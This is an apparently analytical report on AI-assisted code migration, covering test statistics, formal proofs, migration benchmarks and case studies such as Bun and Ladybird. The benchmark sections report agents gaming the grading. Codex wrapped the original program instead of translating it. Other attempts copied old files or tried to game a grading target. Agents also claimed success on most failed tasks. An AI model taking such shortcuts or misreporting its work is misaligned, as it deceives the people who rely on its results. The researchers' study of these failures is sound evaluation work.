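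Cognition probably draws this line too sharply, though. Engineers can create the clean pairs of inputs and outputs that it says transactional systems lack by recording what each transaction reads and writes. The hard part is adding the recording tools to a live system that managers are afraid to change. The estimate also predates several stronger models, and Cognition has some reason to describe the work that agents can't do as difficult, because it offers its own engineers for that work.

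There are COBOL compilers for Linux, so Cognition overstates the problem when it says that agents can't run COBOL because they work on Linux machines and COBOL runs on mainframes. But Linux lacks the mainframe's transaction software and file systems, and many programs won't run without them. For those programs, an agent can still use recorded outputs, as Devin did, but it can't run the old program on a new input. If no recorded balance exceeds $99,709.18, the agent can't discover the missing digit by testing.

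If a bank's old program has charged too high a fee since 1991, a perfect translation will charge the same fee. The cleanest procedure is to reproduce the old behaviour first, bugs included, and correct the fee in a separate change after comparing the two programs. Otherwise every overcharged account shows up as a difference, and real translation errors are easy to miss among them. This makes less sense for security holes in C code, which nobody wants to reproduce even temporarily.

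### How much a run of passes is worth

Suppose that a translation gives a wrong result on a share *p* of real inputs. If the team draws *n* test inputs at random from the real ones, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n
```

Four hundred passes in a row therefore give a bound of 3/400, or 0.75%. At that rate, a million transactions would include 7,500 wrong results. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 400 tests aren't enough to show that. The missing digit is an example of an error rare enough to fall below the bound. To lower the bound to one in a million, the team needs about three million passes in a row.

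For batch work, three million comparisons is not many. A bank with two million accounts gets that many from two nightly runs. For some other software, testing to the required reliability isn't feasible. Aircraft controls, for example, often have a target of about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the same formula, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also concluded that such testing is infeasible for life-critical software in general.

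The formula assumes that the tests are independent and representative, and real tests are neither. The bank's second nightly run covers mostly the same accounts as the first, with slightly different balances. If the translation handles an account correctly on Monday, it will almost certainly do so on Tuesday, so the second night adds far fewer than two million independent tests. Small test suites have the same problem. If 400 tests are 20 cases with 20 minor variations each, the effective sample size is closer to 20, and the bound is about 14%.

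A worse problem is that the tests may not represent the work the system will do in use. A parallel run from March to May includes no year-end, so its passes put no limit on the failure rate in December. Programmers also choose tests for convenience, or because they suspect a bug. Testing the largest balance is a good way to find the missing digit, but extreme cases can't be used to estimate how often ordinary transactions fail. Some code, including most of the functions in `tail`, never runs during testing, so passing tests give no information about it.

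Agents add a further problem because they keep repairing the code until the tests pass. A perfect score on those tests shows that the repair loop has finished, and the 3/*n* bound no longer applies. To use the bound, a team needs hidden tests that the agent never sees. If the team sends failures on those tests back to the agent for repair, it needs a fresh set for the next measurement. Cognition doesn't mention holding back any records in the customs project, so its perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks.

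A failure rate also counts all errors equally, whatever they cost. The rounding error affects half of all accounts and costs one cent in each. The missing digit might affect one account in ten thousand and cost $100,000 in each. Averaged over all accounts, the rounding error costs half a cent per account and the missing digit costs $10, so the rarer error is about two thousand times as expensive.

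### What formal proof now offers

A formal proof can cover inputs that nobody ever tests. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models very well. It doesn't matter if they make things up, because the checker rejects the bad proof and the model tries again.

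No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Froimovich and colleagues cited this limit in 2025 when they dismissed formal proof as impractical for COBOL-to-Java translation. But a particular pair can often be proved equivalent, and for C and Rust such proofs have become surprisingly cheap.

The strongest result so far comes from *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026). The researchers had an OpenAI model translate 519 small C programs into Rust, then tried to prove each translation correct. Their tool, R2C2, compiles both versions into LLVM IR, an intermediate code that C and Rust compilers share, so one set of formal rules covers both programs. One agent works out how the inputs correspond, for example by matching a C array and its separate length to a single Rust list. Another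 agent writes the proof, and the proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects it.

Testing usually can't check a loop fully, because a loop can run any number of times. In R2C2, the agent looks for a condition that is true whenever both programs start another pass through their loops. It then proves that if the condition holds before one pass, either both loops stop with matching results or the condition holds again. The proof covers any number of passes, even if the loops never end.

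The proof shows that the C program was allowed to do everything the Rust program can do, but not the reverse. If the C program reads past the end of an array, the rules of C allow any result, so the Rust version may safely stop with an error. This definition of a correct translation solves much of the problem of security holes, because the translation doesn't have to copy them.

Kim and colleagues proved 486 of the 519 translations correct. R2C2 couldn't handle seven, and for the remaining 26 it reported an input on which the two versions differ. Only three of these reports were real errors. One occurs only when a text has more than four billion characters. The C program stores the length in a variable too small to hold it, so the length becomes 3 and the program copies three characters. The Rust program makes the same mistake with the length but then reads the whole text and crashes. The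 other two errors appear only when the computer runs out of memory. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss all three errors, though many companies would be willing to ignore them.

The researchers also ran two earlier tools on the same translations. VERT, which follows each loop for at most 14 passes, approved 158 of them, and RustAssure approved 147, but approval by either tool does not cover all inputs.

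These programs are still small, averaging 13 lines, and the longest has 154. The researchers chose by hand which inputs each proof had to cover, such as only positive numbers. They also proved the main functions of a 312-line image library that reads and writes files, but their support for files is basic. If the C program reads a file in several steps and the Rust program reads it in one, the proof can fail even though the results are identical. Every proof also relies on R2C2 describing LLVM IR and the library functions correctly.

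*Heimdall* (2026) also requires a formal check of equivalence before it accepts a translation to Rust. It works on eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel. These programs are unusually well suited to formal checking because the kernel only accepts programs simple enough for it to analyse.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest recent project, in which Claude instead proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The proofs cover 239 small test programs that call these libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that, for any input under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks, and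 Claude also repaired bugs it found.

Those proofs assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, and a simplified model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. They leave out the parts of a library that the test programs don't call. They also don't compare two programs, so they wouldn't catch a translation that runs without crashing but pays $2.92 every month instead of $2.91. They therefore don't show that AI can verify a migration of this size, but they do show that it can write proofs about the compiled code of real libraries, which are far larger than the programs in the R2C2 study. Such proofs may even make some migrations unnecessary, because the owner of a C library has less reason to move it to Rust if AI can cheaply prove that it has no memory errors.

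As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the weak point. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of programs with formal specifications, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of 161 entries. CLEVER's creators had accepted all of these specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), drawing on experience at a company that sells verification, similarly argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling.

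Translation avoids part of this problem, since the old program can serve as the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a translation from Rocq to Lean in which software generated the specifications from the source code. People had to define the generator only once, regardless of how much code was translated. The company reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification. But Rocq and Lean are both languages for writing proofs, so this is close to the easiest case. For the interest program, a bank would need formal descriptions of COBOL arithmetic under the bank's compiler settings and of the mainframe's files. For the withdrawal program, it would also need a formal description of the database.

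Errors can also occur in code just outside what was proved. On the blog kirancodes, a programmer describes having Claude attack a formally verified compression library overnight, with about 106 million fuzzing runs. Claude found two bugs, both outside the proved code. This is a very good result for the proof but less reassuring for a migration, where much of the work involves files, interfaces and neighbouring systems.

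### Who pays for the checking

Machine time for proofs is already cheap. R2C2 averaged 23 minutes and $2.91 per translation, with a median cost of $1.09. The most expensive translation, of code with three nested loops, cost $44.31. The average is about 22 cents per line of C. At that price, proving a translation of all 14,423 lines of `tail` would cost about $3,200.

That figure is surely too low. The two proofs for the image library took almost 20 hours, about twice as long per line as those for the small programs, and `tail` does far more with files. But even ten times the price would be roughly what a programmer earns in a few months. The main obstacle to proving whole migrations is that the tools can't yet handle most of the code.

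The time people spend on checking is harder to reduce. R2C2's researchers had to examine 26 reported differences to find three real errors. VERT had a higher share of false alarms, at least 120 of its 132 reports. Differential testing and parallel running create the same kind of work, and on a bank's system the person investigating often has to know both the code and the business.

Building test environments also takes a lot of labour. Froimovich and colleagues explain that testing each translated COBOL paragraph separately means building an environment for each one, which takes too much work. When all the paragraphs are tested together, the program rarely passes at first. If a program has ten paragraphs and the model translates each correctly 90% of the time, the whole program is right only about 35% of the time, and a failure doesn't show which paragraph caused it. While developing IBM's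 translator, they therefore combined simple automatic checks with AI judges, and they say this greatly reduced the work for experts. In the product itself, a developer still reviews each translated method before it goes into the program.

Practitioners often say that testing takes half or more of a migration's total effort, but this is a rule of thumb, and good measurements are hard to find. Companies that publish accounts of their migrations tend to report the total saving, not the hours spent on each activity.

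AI can raise testing's share of a project's effort without creating more work for testers, just by reducing other work. Suppose a project needs 100 person-months: 30 for translation, 50 for testing and 20 for everything else. If AI cuts translation to 3 and changes nothing else, the total falls to 73, and testing rises from 50% to 68% of the effort.

AI can also reduce the work of testing. Agents can port old tests, build harnesses and sort thousands of differences by likely cause. The evidence that this saves people time overall is thin and comes mostly from vendors. Cognition, for example, describes a project at the Brazilian bank Itaú to change the format of a tax number throughout its COBOL code. Cognition says the bank's engineers had to watch every session and correct errors by hand when they used other companies' agents, but when they used its own agent, Devin, the bank's experts wrote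 the rules down in advance. The project involved no translation and Cognition is promoting its own product, but its account suggests that some of the work moved from reviewing code to writing instructions.

Kleppmann would go further and replace human review of AI-written code with proofs. In a migration, this is realistic first for self-contained calculations such as the interest rule. For the rest, people will probably read less code and spend more time deciding whether a difference matters. Forecasters would benefit most from knowing how many hours people spend on such decisions per thousand lines of migrated code, but companies almost never publish that figure.

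## What the benchmarks measure and where scores stand

Benchmark scores are much easier to find than working hours. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and grades all the results in the same way, so it ought to show how good AI has become at code translation. But scores for similar-sounding work run from about 10% to 98%, and even a single model can land almost anywhere in that range. Vals AI's *Code Migration* and OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* both cover GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, tested it too:

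| What the score counts | Who tested it | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of checks passed, 20 migrations of various kinds | Hong and colleagues | 84.1% |
| Average hidden-test pass rate, 10 COBOL systems translated to Java | Vals AI, version 1.0 | about 70% |
| Average hidden-test pass rate, 120 translations between modern languages | Vals AI, version 1.0 | 47.2% |
| Average test pass rate, a new database written in each of 20 languages | OpenAI | 26.8% |
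| Migrations accepted after every check | Hong and colleagues | 4 of 20 |
| Full reproductions, translations between modern languages | Vals AI, version 1.0 | 0 of 120 |

All six figures can be right because they come from different tasks and scoring methods. A half-working program earns partial credit in an average score but is not counted as a full reproduction.

### Translating between modern languages

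Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, has each model translate 30 open-source command-line programs, each written in Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust or C++, into the other four languages, which makes 120 tasks. The model works offline with the source code and a set of instructions. The grader builds the new program and runs roughly 100 to 400 hidden tests on it from the command line, so the same tests work in any language. A separate check gives a score of zero to any submission that calls the original program, copies reference files, contains the expected answers or is in the wrong language.

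The main score is the average hidden-test pass rate. On October 29, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first of 79 models on version 1.0, which also includes the COBOL systems, with 69.83%. Gemini 4 Argon had 68.17% and GPT-6 Astra 67.74%. Vals AI has since replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, where the top score in November was 86.88%. Because version 1.1 has revised tests and runs in a harness called Pi, the 17-point difference doesn't measure a month of progress.

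The target language makes surprisingly little difference. Averaged over all models, pass rates range from 21.9% for Rust to 23.1% for Java. The test includes no C, so the trouble with C pointers doesn't arise, and most of the source languages manage memory for the programmer. The model also only has to match a program's behaviour on the command line, so it can redesign everything inside the program.

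### COBOL scores, from "rarely works" to 98%

The ten COBOL systems in version 1.0 are a mix of open-source programs and synthetic ones that Vals AI built for the benchmark. They involve file formats, batch jobs, terminal screens and stored data. Each of the 40 source programs has equal weight, so COBOL makes up a quarter of the overall score, and anyone can work out the COBOL average from the other two figures. For Claude Sonnet 5.5:

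```
COBOL = 4 × overall − 3 × modern languages
      = 4 × 69.83 − 3 × 69.8
      ≈ 69.9
```

The same calculation gives a COBOL score of 70%, within rounding, for 14 of the top 20 models, and no model scores higher. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT 5.5 both get 70% on COBOL, although they score 63.5% and 36.9% on modern languages. If the difficulty of the COBOL were holding these models back, the stronger ones would score higher. The simplest explanation is that they all got full marks on seven systems and zero on the other three, perhaps because of a fault in the tests. If version 1.1 removed such a fault, that alone could add as much as 7.5 points to the overall score, almost half of the 17-point jump.

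This makes OpenAI's own COBOL result easier to believe, which is useful because OpenAI designed the test and ran its own models on it. In October 2026 the company reported that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.9% on moving an existing COBOL codebase to another language while preserving its behaviour. If 70% was the highest possible score on the Vals AI test, both results suggest that current models translate COBOL programs of benchmark size almost perfectly. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, cautions that translating the code is only half the challenge for a company, which also has to preserve business logic, arithmetic precision and production behaviour.

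An earlier test, *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026), gave much worse results. It has hundreds of tasks in old languages, 46% of them in COBOL and 32% in Java 7, with the rest in BASIC, an old form of C, Fortran and assembly. The agent fixes bugs, adds features or translates code, and hidden tests grade the result. In April 2026, 12 combinations of model and agent solved between 16.9% and 42.5% of the tasks. They scored about twice as high on fixing bugs as on writing new features, and about twice as high on new features as on migration. According to the paper, translation from COBOL to Java, Rust or C++ "rarely works".

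In 97% of the failures, the agent concluded that it had solved the task. One payroll program deducted $275 for health insurance instead of $125, which also made the totals wrong. It compiled, ran and passed 24 of its 29 tests. It would score 83% if graded by the share of tests passed, but in Legacy-Bench it counts as a failure. Tchourakov and colleagues found that agents were best at fixing Java, where a crash shows which line went wrong, and worst at fixing COBOL, where a wrong field declaration often just produces a wrong number.

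Better models explain only part of the difference between "rarely works" and 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is from the same generation as Opus 4.6, one of the models in Legacy-Bench, and it scores about 69% on Vals AI's COBOL systems, just below the apparent ceiling. So the tasks must also differ a lot. Many Legacy-Bench tasks require files that match byte for byte, with packed decimals and EBCDIC, the mainframe's text encoding. One task involves five modules and three output files with different record formats.

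Tchourakov and colleagues suggest instead that the difficulty of migration depends on the target language rather than the source. That fits the agents' fairly good translations of Fortran into C++, but not their difficulty with COBOL, since the targets there included Java and C++, which the models write well. The data formats seem a better explanation, and a bank would also have to get them right.

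### Almost right and exactly right

Vals AI also counts how many of the 120 modern-language translations reach a given hidden-test pass rate. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the tests on 89 of them and at least 65% on 78, but it didn't fully reproduce any program. Only Claude Fable 5 fully reproduced any, with 6 of the 120, although its average was lower (60.1% against Astra's 67.5%). Vals AI did this analysis when Astra still led the table, so it may not hold for the two models now above it.

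Some of this gap is plain arithmetic. Suppose that a task has 200 hidden tests and the translation passes each with a chance of 99%. If the tests were independent, the chance of passing all of them would be:

```
0.99^200 ≈ 0.13
```

Failures cluster because one missing feature can fail thirty tests at once, so full reproduction is more common than this formula predicts from the average. It is still rare enough that an average of 70% is almost useless for estimating how often it happens.

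Hong and colleagues built their benchmark around this problem. It has 20 migrations of real open-source software, including SQLite and zlib. Seven change the programming language, seven change the framework an application is built on, three move it to another platform and three replace the tools that build it. An agent gets 6 to 30 hours, and its work then goes through three stages of grading. An AI judge reads both versions and decides whether the agent really did the migration. A fixed set of hidden checks, 130,118 across the 20 tasks, compares the new program's behaviour with outputs recorded from the original. Then six other agents get an hour each to find an input on which the two versions differ. They have to supply a test that runs, passes on the original and fails on the new version, so an unsupported complaint can't sink a migration. The score for one task is:

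```
0                  if the judge or any fixed check rejects it
0.4 + 0.6 × s/6    otherwise
```

Here *s* is the number of agents that found no difference. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 92.8% of the fixed checks on average. Eleven of its 20 migrations passed every fixed check and satisfied the judge. The six agents then found differences in six of those 11, so five migrations were accepted. The model's overall score was 47 out of 100.

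Across all eight models and their settings, only 28 of 520 attempts passed all three stages. Language changes were the hardest, with 4 of 182 attempts accepted, though that figure combines strong models with weak ones and high effort settings with low ones. Hong and colleagues published in August 2026 and didn't test the GPT-6 models or Claude Sonnet 5.5, so current results are probably better.

Many attempts narrowly failed. Of the 340 that the judge accepted as real migrations, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed all of them. Eighteen attempts failed exactly one check. On one web application, four models each passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks and failed the same one because the new version used a different form of address for the home page, which would break people's bookmarks. On a Python library, five models produced a package without its long description, so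 its public page would have been blank.

Hong and colleagues argue that a replacement with even one such fault is not acceptable. That standard is right for the capability milestone if nobody will check the work, but it is too strict for the use milestone. A programmer could fill in a blank description in minutes, and a team that saw the failed check could send the work back to the agent, which the benchmark doesn't allow. The agents' further findings are more worrying because no fixed check had caught them. The agents found differences in 60 of the 88 migrations that had passed every earlier check, usually within about 17 minutes. In one case, the original library accepted a comma as the decimal separator in a time, as in `21:59:43,10`, but the translation treated the same text as an ordinary string. A company with such times in its old records would discover the difference after switching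 to the translation.

In at least one task, translating a C library called cmark, the strict judging makes the benchmark understate how often agents achieve functional equivalence. Five attempts produced Rust that passed every fixed check, but the judge rejected them because they copied the C program's structure statement by statement, including its manual memory management. That is a fair reason to reject them if the goal is safe Rust, but they are still translations in the ordinary sense. The judge was otherwise fairly reliable. Two researchers reviewed 156 attempts and agreed with it on 140, and when they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter.

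### Why larger programs score lower

The clearest evidence on program size is from Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMod-Bench*. They collected 21 open-source projects in eight languages, from a 14-line web service to a 211,000-line calculator, and had agents translate each into another language. As at Vals AI, the tests only use the program's outside interface, here either the command line or web requests. Four combinations of agent and model gave these average hidden-test pass rates:

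| Size of the original | Projects | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 lines | 7 | 66.9% |
| Over 50,000 lines | 11 | 15.3% |

Agents scored 91.3% on the small projects, and nearly all the missing points come from one agent's zero on a small task manager. On the large projects, agents mostly built programs that ran but lacked most of the features. For instance, the to-do program taskwarrior has more than 52 commands, and the agents typically wrote 10 to 12. For a website generator of 122,000 lines, one agent wrote only 1,059 lines before stopping.

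Each agent had four hours but spent an average of 16 to 39 minutes per project. Li and colleagues think the agents couldn't judge the size of the job before starting. If so, the collapse partly reflects weak persistence and planning, which better models and harnesses can improve. Newer agents do at least work for longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, spent an average of 3 hours and 20 minutes on each task in Vals AI's benchmark.

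The effect of size is also hard to separate from that of subject matter. The 211,000-line calculator needs a symbolic mathematics engine, and no agent wrote more than a basic arithmetic evaluator. A payroll system of the same size might consist mostly of simple rules. A low pass rate can also come from one small mistake. One translation of a 10,000-line program that counts lines of code had an off-by-one error in its counts and passed 3.6% of its tests. A different model in the same harness produced a translation that passed 99.5%.

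This study tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are old by now, so 15.3% is a poor estimate of what current models would score on the large projects. It is more likely that scores still fall as projects get larger, even if less steeply. A forecaster who applies a score from 5,000-line programs to a bank's system is assuming that scores no longer fall with size.

### The same model in different harnesses

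Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in two harnesses. It averaged 30.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 43.0% in the open-source OpenCode. They conclude that the design of the agent can matter as much as the model. But 4.8 points of the 12.6-point gap come from one of the 21 projects, the small task manager, where Codex scored 0% and OpenCode 100%. Each harness attempted each project only once, so a single bad run can lower its average by that much.

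Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* compares nine harnesses in 12 configurations on general software engineering tasks, all using Kimi K3. Out of 30 trials per configuration, the best solved 20 (66.7%) and the worst 15 (50.0%), a difference that could easily be chance. Median cost per task varied far more, from $1.05 to $18.34, so harnesses with similar success rates can differ many times over in cost. Better evidence that harnesses affect quality comes from systems such as Req2Rust, which beat Claude Code by more than 20 points when both used the same model.

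Kimi K3's results also show how misleading it is to compare scores across benchmarks. It passed 93.9% of the fixed checks in Hong and colleagues' benchmark, more than any other model, yet only two of its 20 migrations were acceptable. On Vals AI's translations between modern languages, it scored 1.5%. Part of the reason is that in a change of build tools, most of the program can stay as it is and will keep passing its checks, while in Vals AI's test the model has to write every line in the new language. A time limit may also have cut off many of Kimi K3's attempts at Vals AI, where it averaged over four hours per task, one of the longest times in the table. Hong and colleagues' benchmark gave it at least six hours, and at least twelve for a change of language.

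### Hidden tests, shortcuts and who built the test

ENCRUST finished with every test passing, but it ran those tests after each change, so its 100% can't be compared with 70% on hidden tests.

Agents have also found ways to pass without translating anything. In a trial version of RepoMod-Bench with ten projects, Codex scored 99.5%, but when Li and colleagues checked the code, they found only three real translations. In five projects, Codex had written a small program that ran the original and passed on its output, and in the other two it had used outside libraries or existing projects. The agent's log for one project includes the remark that running the original "feels like cheating". After the researchers banned these shortcuts in the instructions, Codex scored 30.4%, although on a larger and harder set of projects.

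This kind of shortcut is easy in a migration because the old program already works. A bug-fixing benchmark can use tests that fail before the repair and pass after it, but in a migration the original program passes every test from the start, so adding tests doesn't expose the shortcut. Thirty attempts in Hong and colleagues' benchmark, including the five cmark translations, passed every fixed check but failed the judge. Some contained copies of the old files under new names, or the old code wrapped in a thin layer of the new language.

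Benchmark developers now take several precautions. Vals AI inspects each submission for such tricks. *XStack* (2026), which has agents move machine-learning projects to a new framework and new hardware, forbids the old framework while the new program runs and hides the target result from the agent. Even so, there were two attempts to game the grading target while the benchmark was being built, one involving a clamped metric and the other a copied checkpoint (a saved state of a trained model). Neither affects the final results.

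Test contamination is harder to rule out. A benchmark is contaminated if the models saw its tasks or answers in training, and most of these benchmarks use public code. Some of RepoMod-Bench's projects have public versions in the target language. For example, one task is to translate the command-line tool jq from C into Go, and a well-known Go version, gojq, already exists. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* argues, about a related benchmark, that a model that has seen an answer can't necessarily reproduce it. The best agent passed only 50.9% of the tests for jq, so contamination probably didn't give it the answer. Familiarity with the program may still have helped, and an agent wouldn't have that familiarity with a bank's private COBOL.

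Whoever builds a test also decides what counts as success. *CodeMeepo* (2026) makes this point about tests that an agent writes or translates for itself, and separates them from the tests that judge the final result. Benchmark builders can also have commercial interests. OpenAI has a reason to publish a test on which its models do well. Tchourakov and colleagues work for Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid, and they report that Droid beats the model makers' own agents on the same models. A hard benchmark helps them make that case. None of this makes the scores wrong, but a test from someone with nothing to sell to migration teams would be more useful than more precise scores on the current ones.

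### Similar names, different work

Several benchmarks cited in discussions of migration test other tasks. The most prominent is OpenAI's MultiLangBench, in which the model builds a SQLite-compatible database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages, including COBOL and Fortran. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4%, up from 26.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* (Daws, 2026) describes this as an average test pass rate, so it isn't the share of databases that work completely, and it could hide weak results in a few languages.

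The result is relevant to people who maintain COBOL. But like the 2024 test of GPT-4, it measures how well a model writes the language rather than how well it reads it, and a new database has no old quirks to find and reproduce. The rise from 26.8% to 87.4% therefore doesn't give forecasters a measure of progress in migration.

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, is a step further removed from translation. The agent has to write a replacement for a program without seeing its source code, though it can run the program and read the manual. There are 200 programs, some as large as SQLite and the PHP interpreter, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. Vetto has made a revised set of 50 tasks with better checks on the tests. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a similar test from the research group Epoch AI, also without access to the source. A migration team normally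 has the source, so these tests should be harder than translating the same programs. They most resemble real migrations in which the company has lost part of its source code.

Version upgrades, the mildest kind of migration, have their own benchmarks. *MigrationBench* (2025) tests whether AI can move projects from Java 8 to Java 17 or 21. It contains 5,102 projects, including a selected subset of 300. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) also tests Java upgrades, with particular attention to whether the program still behaves as before. High scores on these benchmarks are encouraging for the many companies with old Java code, but they provide little evidence about how well AI can migrate COBOL.

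Framework migration may similarly be too broad a category to have one score. *XStack* reports that moving machine-learning code from the framework PyTorch to JAX on one graphics processor is nearly solved, so it adds a change of hardware to make the task harder. But scores for framework changes in Hong and colleagues' benchmark averaged only 12 out of 100.

### What the benchmarks leave out

All of these benchmarks are far smaller than a bank's whole system. The largest program in RepoMod-Bench has 211,000 lines, and the language changes in Hong and colleagues' benchmark involve at most 39,800. The US Social Security Administration has 60 million lines of COBOL, about 280 times as many as that largest program. All 21 projects in RepoMod-Bench together have less than 3% as many lines as the agency's code. Nobody has tested whether the thousands of programs in such a system would work together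 if a model translated each one separately.

The benchmarks also mostly leave out the mainframe. Tchourakov and colleagues say that Legacy-Bench only approximates job control, which decides which programs run when and with which files, as well as the transaction software CICS and the database IMS. Its COBOL tasks run in an ordinary container with a free compiler. Vals AI's COBOL systems do include batch jobs and stored data, but a test program that saves some records is much simpler than a live database that many other programs use. There is also no score for converting decades of customer data, or for choosing a night to switch over, keeping the old system ready and going back to it if something fails.

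The choice of programs also favours AI. Li and colleagues accepted only projects with a standard interface and plenty of existing tests, and Hong and colleagues needed originals that they could build and run repeatedly. Nobody could grade the results without these requirements, but they exclude many legacy systems, which often have few tests, an undocumented interface and a program that runs on only one machine.

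Benchmarks also don't measure how long people need to check a translation. One model might pass 95% of the tests with its mistakes all in one obvious module, while another passes 97% with small errors spread over every file. The second scores higher but could easily take more work to finish. For the use milestone, the time spent checking matters more than the two-point difference in score.

Live systems also have users who depend on behaviour that nobody thought to test. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes this problem in the service through which customers reach its Claude models. Claude wrote a first Rust version of the core code in about a week. Anthropic then needed a way to check whether the new version handled real requests as the old one did, including oddities that the test suite didn't cover.

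## What completed AI-assisted migrations report

Finished migrations show how translated code behaves once people depend on it, which benchmarks can't. But teams choose which projects to write about, and many of the writers sell the tools they used. Several accounts from 2026 are still detailed enough to be useful. The best ones describe migrations between modern languages, while accounts of COBOL projects tend to be short and vague.

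### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In May 2026 Sumner translated all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days, mainly to end a steady stream of memory bugs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one engineer supervising about 64 copies of Claude at a time. The work cost around $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig.

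Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, the agents started on the rest. One Claude translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the translator's reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't sway them. When the agents kept making the same mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. The first complete version had about 16,000 compiler errors, and the agents fixed them in roughly 12 hours, according to Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

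The project depended on Bun's tests, which are written in TypeScript and so run unchanged on either version of Bun. The Linux suite has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the Rust version into the main codebase only after every test had passed on all six platforms, and says the team skipped or deleted none.

The new version still introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert(...)` always runs the code inside its brackets, while Rust's `debug_assert!(...)` normally runs it only in debug builds, which programmers use for testing. In one place that code added a file to a list, so release builds never added the file and a development feature broke. Elsewhere, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This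 cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit.

The 11 days cover the work up to when the Rust code entered the main codebase. Claude Code, which contains Bun, switched to the Rust version on June 17, about six weeks after the rewrite began. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch in July, but noted that Bun itself still offered the new version only as a preview. By then, 11 weeks into the project, the team had done 11 rounds of security review and had been fuzzing Bun's parsers around the clock.

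Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude, so there is good reason to be careful with Sumner's comparison to manual work. This affiliation matters less when judging the rewrite itself, because the code is public and other companies already run it. The rewrite also seems to have achieved Sumner's goal. In one test, the old version was using 6.7 GB of memory after 2,000 consecutive builds, while the new one was using 0.6 GB.

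### Ladybird: identical output, byte for byte

Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, reports a smaller port with a stricter check. Kling, who founded the independent web browser Ladybird, used Claude Code and Codex to move the front end of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to about 25,000 lines of Rust in about two weeks. The front end turns JavaScript into bytecode, the simple instructions that the rest of the engine runs. Kling decided what to port, in what order and in what style, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

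The Rust version had to produce exactly the same bytecode as the C++ version. This is an unusually good target because a computer can check it, without anyone deciding whether a difference matters. All 65,359 tests passed. Kling also browsed the web while running every piece of JavaScript through both versions, a small-scale form of parallel running. Ladybird (2026) announced in its February update that the Rust version was the default on all platforms by the end of the month. In July, according to Ladybird, the developers were also moving the browser's style and layout code to Rust.

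Kling doesn't sell a coding tool, which makes this one of the more trustworthy accounts. It also mentions the project's failed attempt to adopt Swift as a second language in 2024. The project later removed all of its Swift code because Swift didn't work well enough with the existing C++ and had limited support outside Apple's systems. Faster translation wouldn't have prevented this failure, because the problem was the choice of language.

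### A Fortran simulator with no tests

Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes the project most like a typical legacy migration. Mistral, a French AI company that sells this service, helped a European energy operator move part of a reservoir simulator from Fortran 77 to C++. The simulator has 300,000 lines, no test suite, and documentation scattered across old PDFs and code comments. The first stage covered 40,000 lines.

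Because there were no tests, the team first built a way to compare the two versions. It added routines to the Fortran program that save the values of variables at chosen points, then loaded those values into tests for the C++ version. In one run, the Fortran program calculated a gas density of 42.71834, so the C++ module had to produce the same number. The operator's engineers chose which intermediate results mattered. More than a hundred agents also documented the old code, starting with the routines that call no others.

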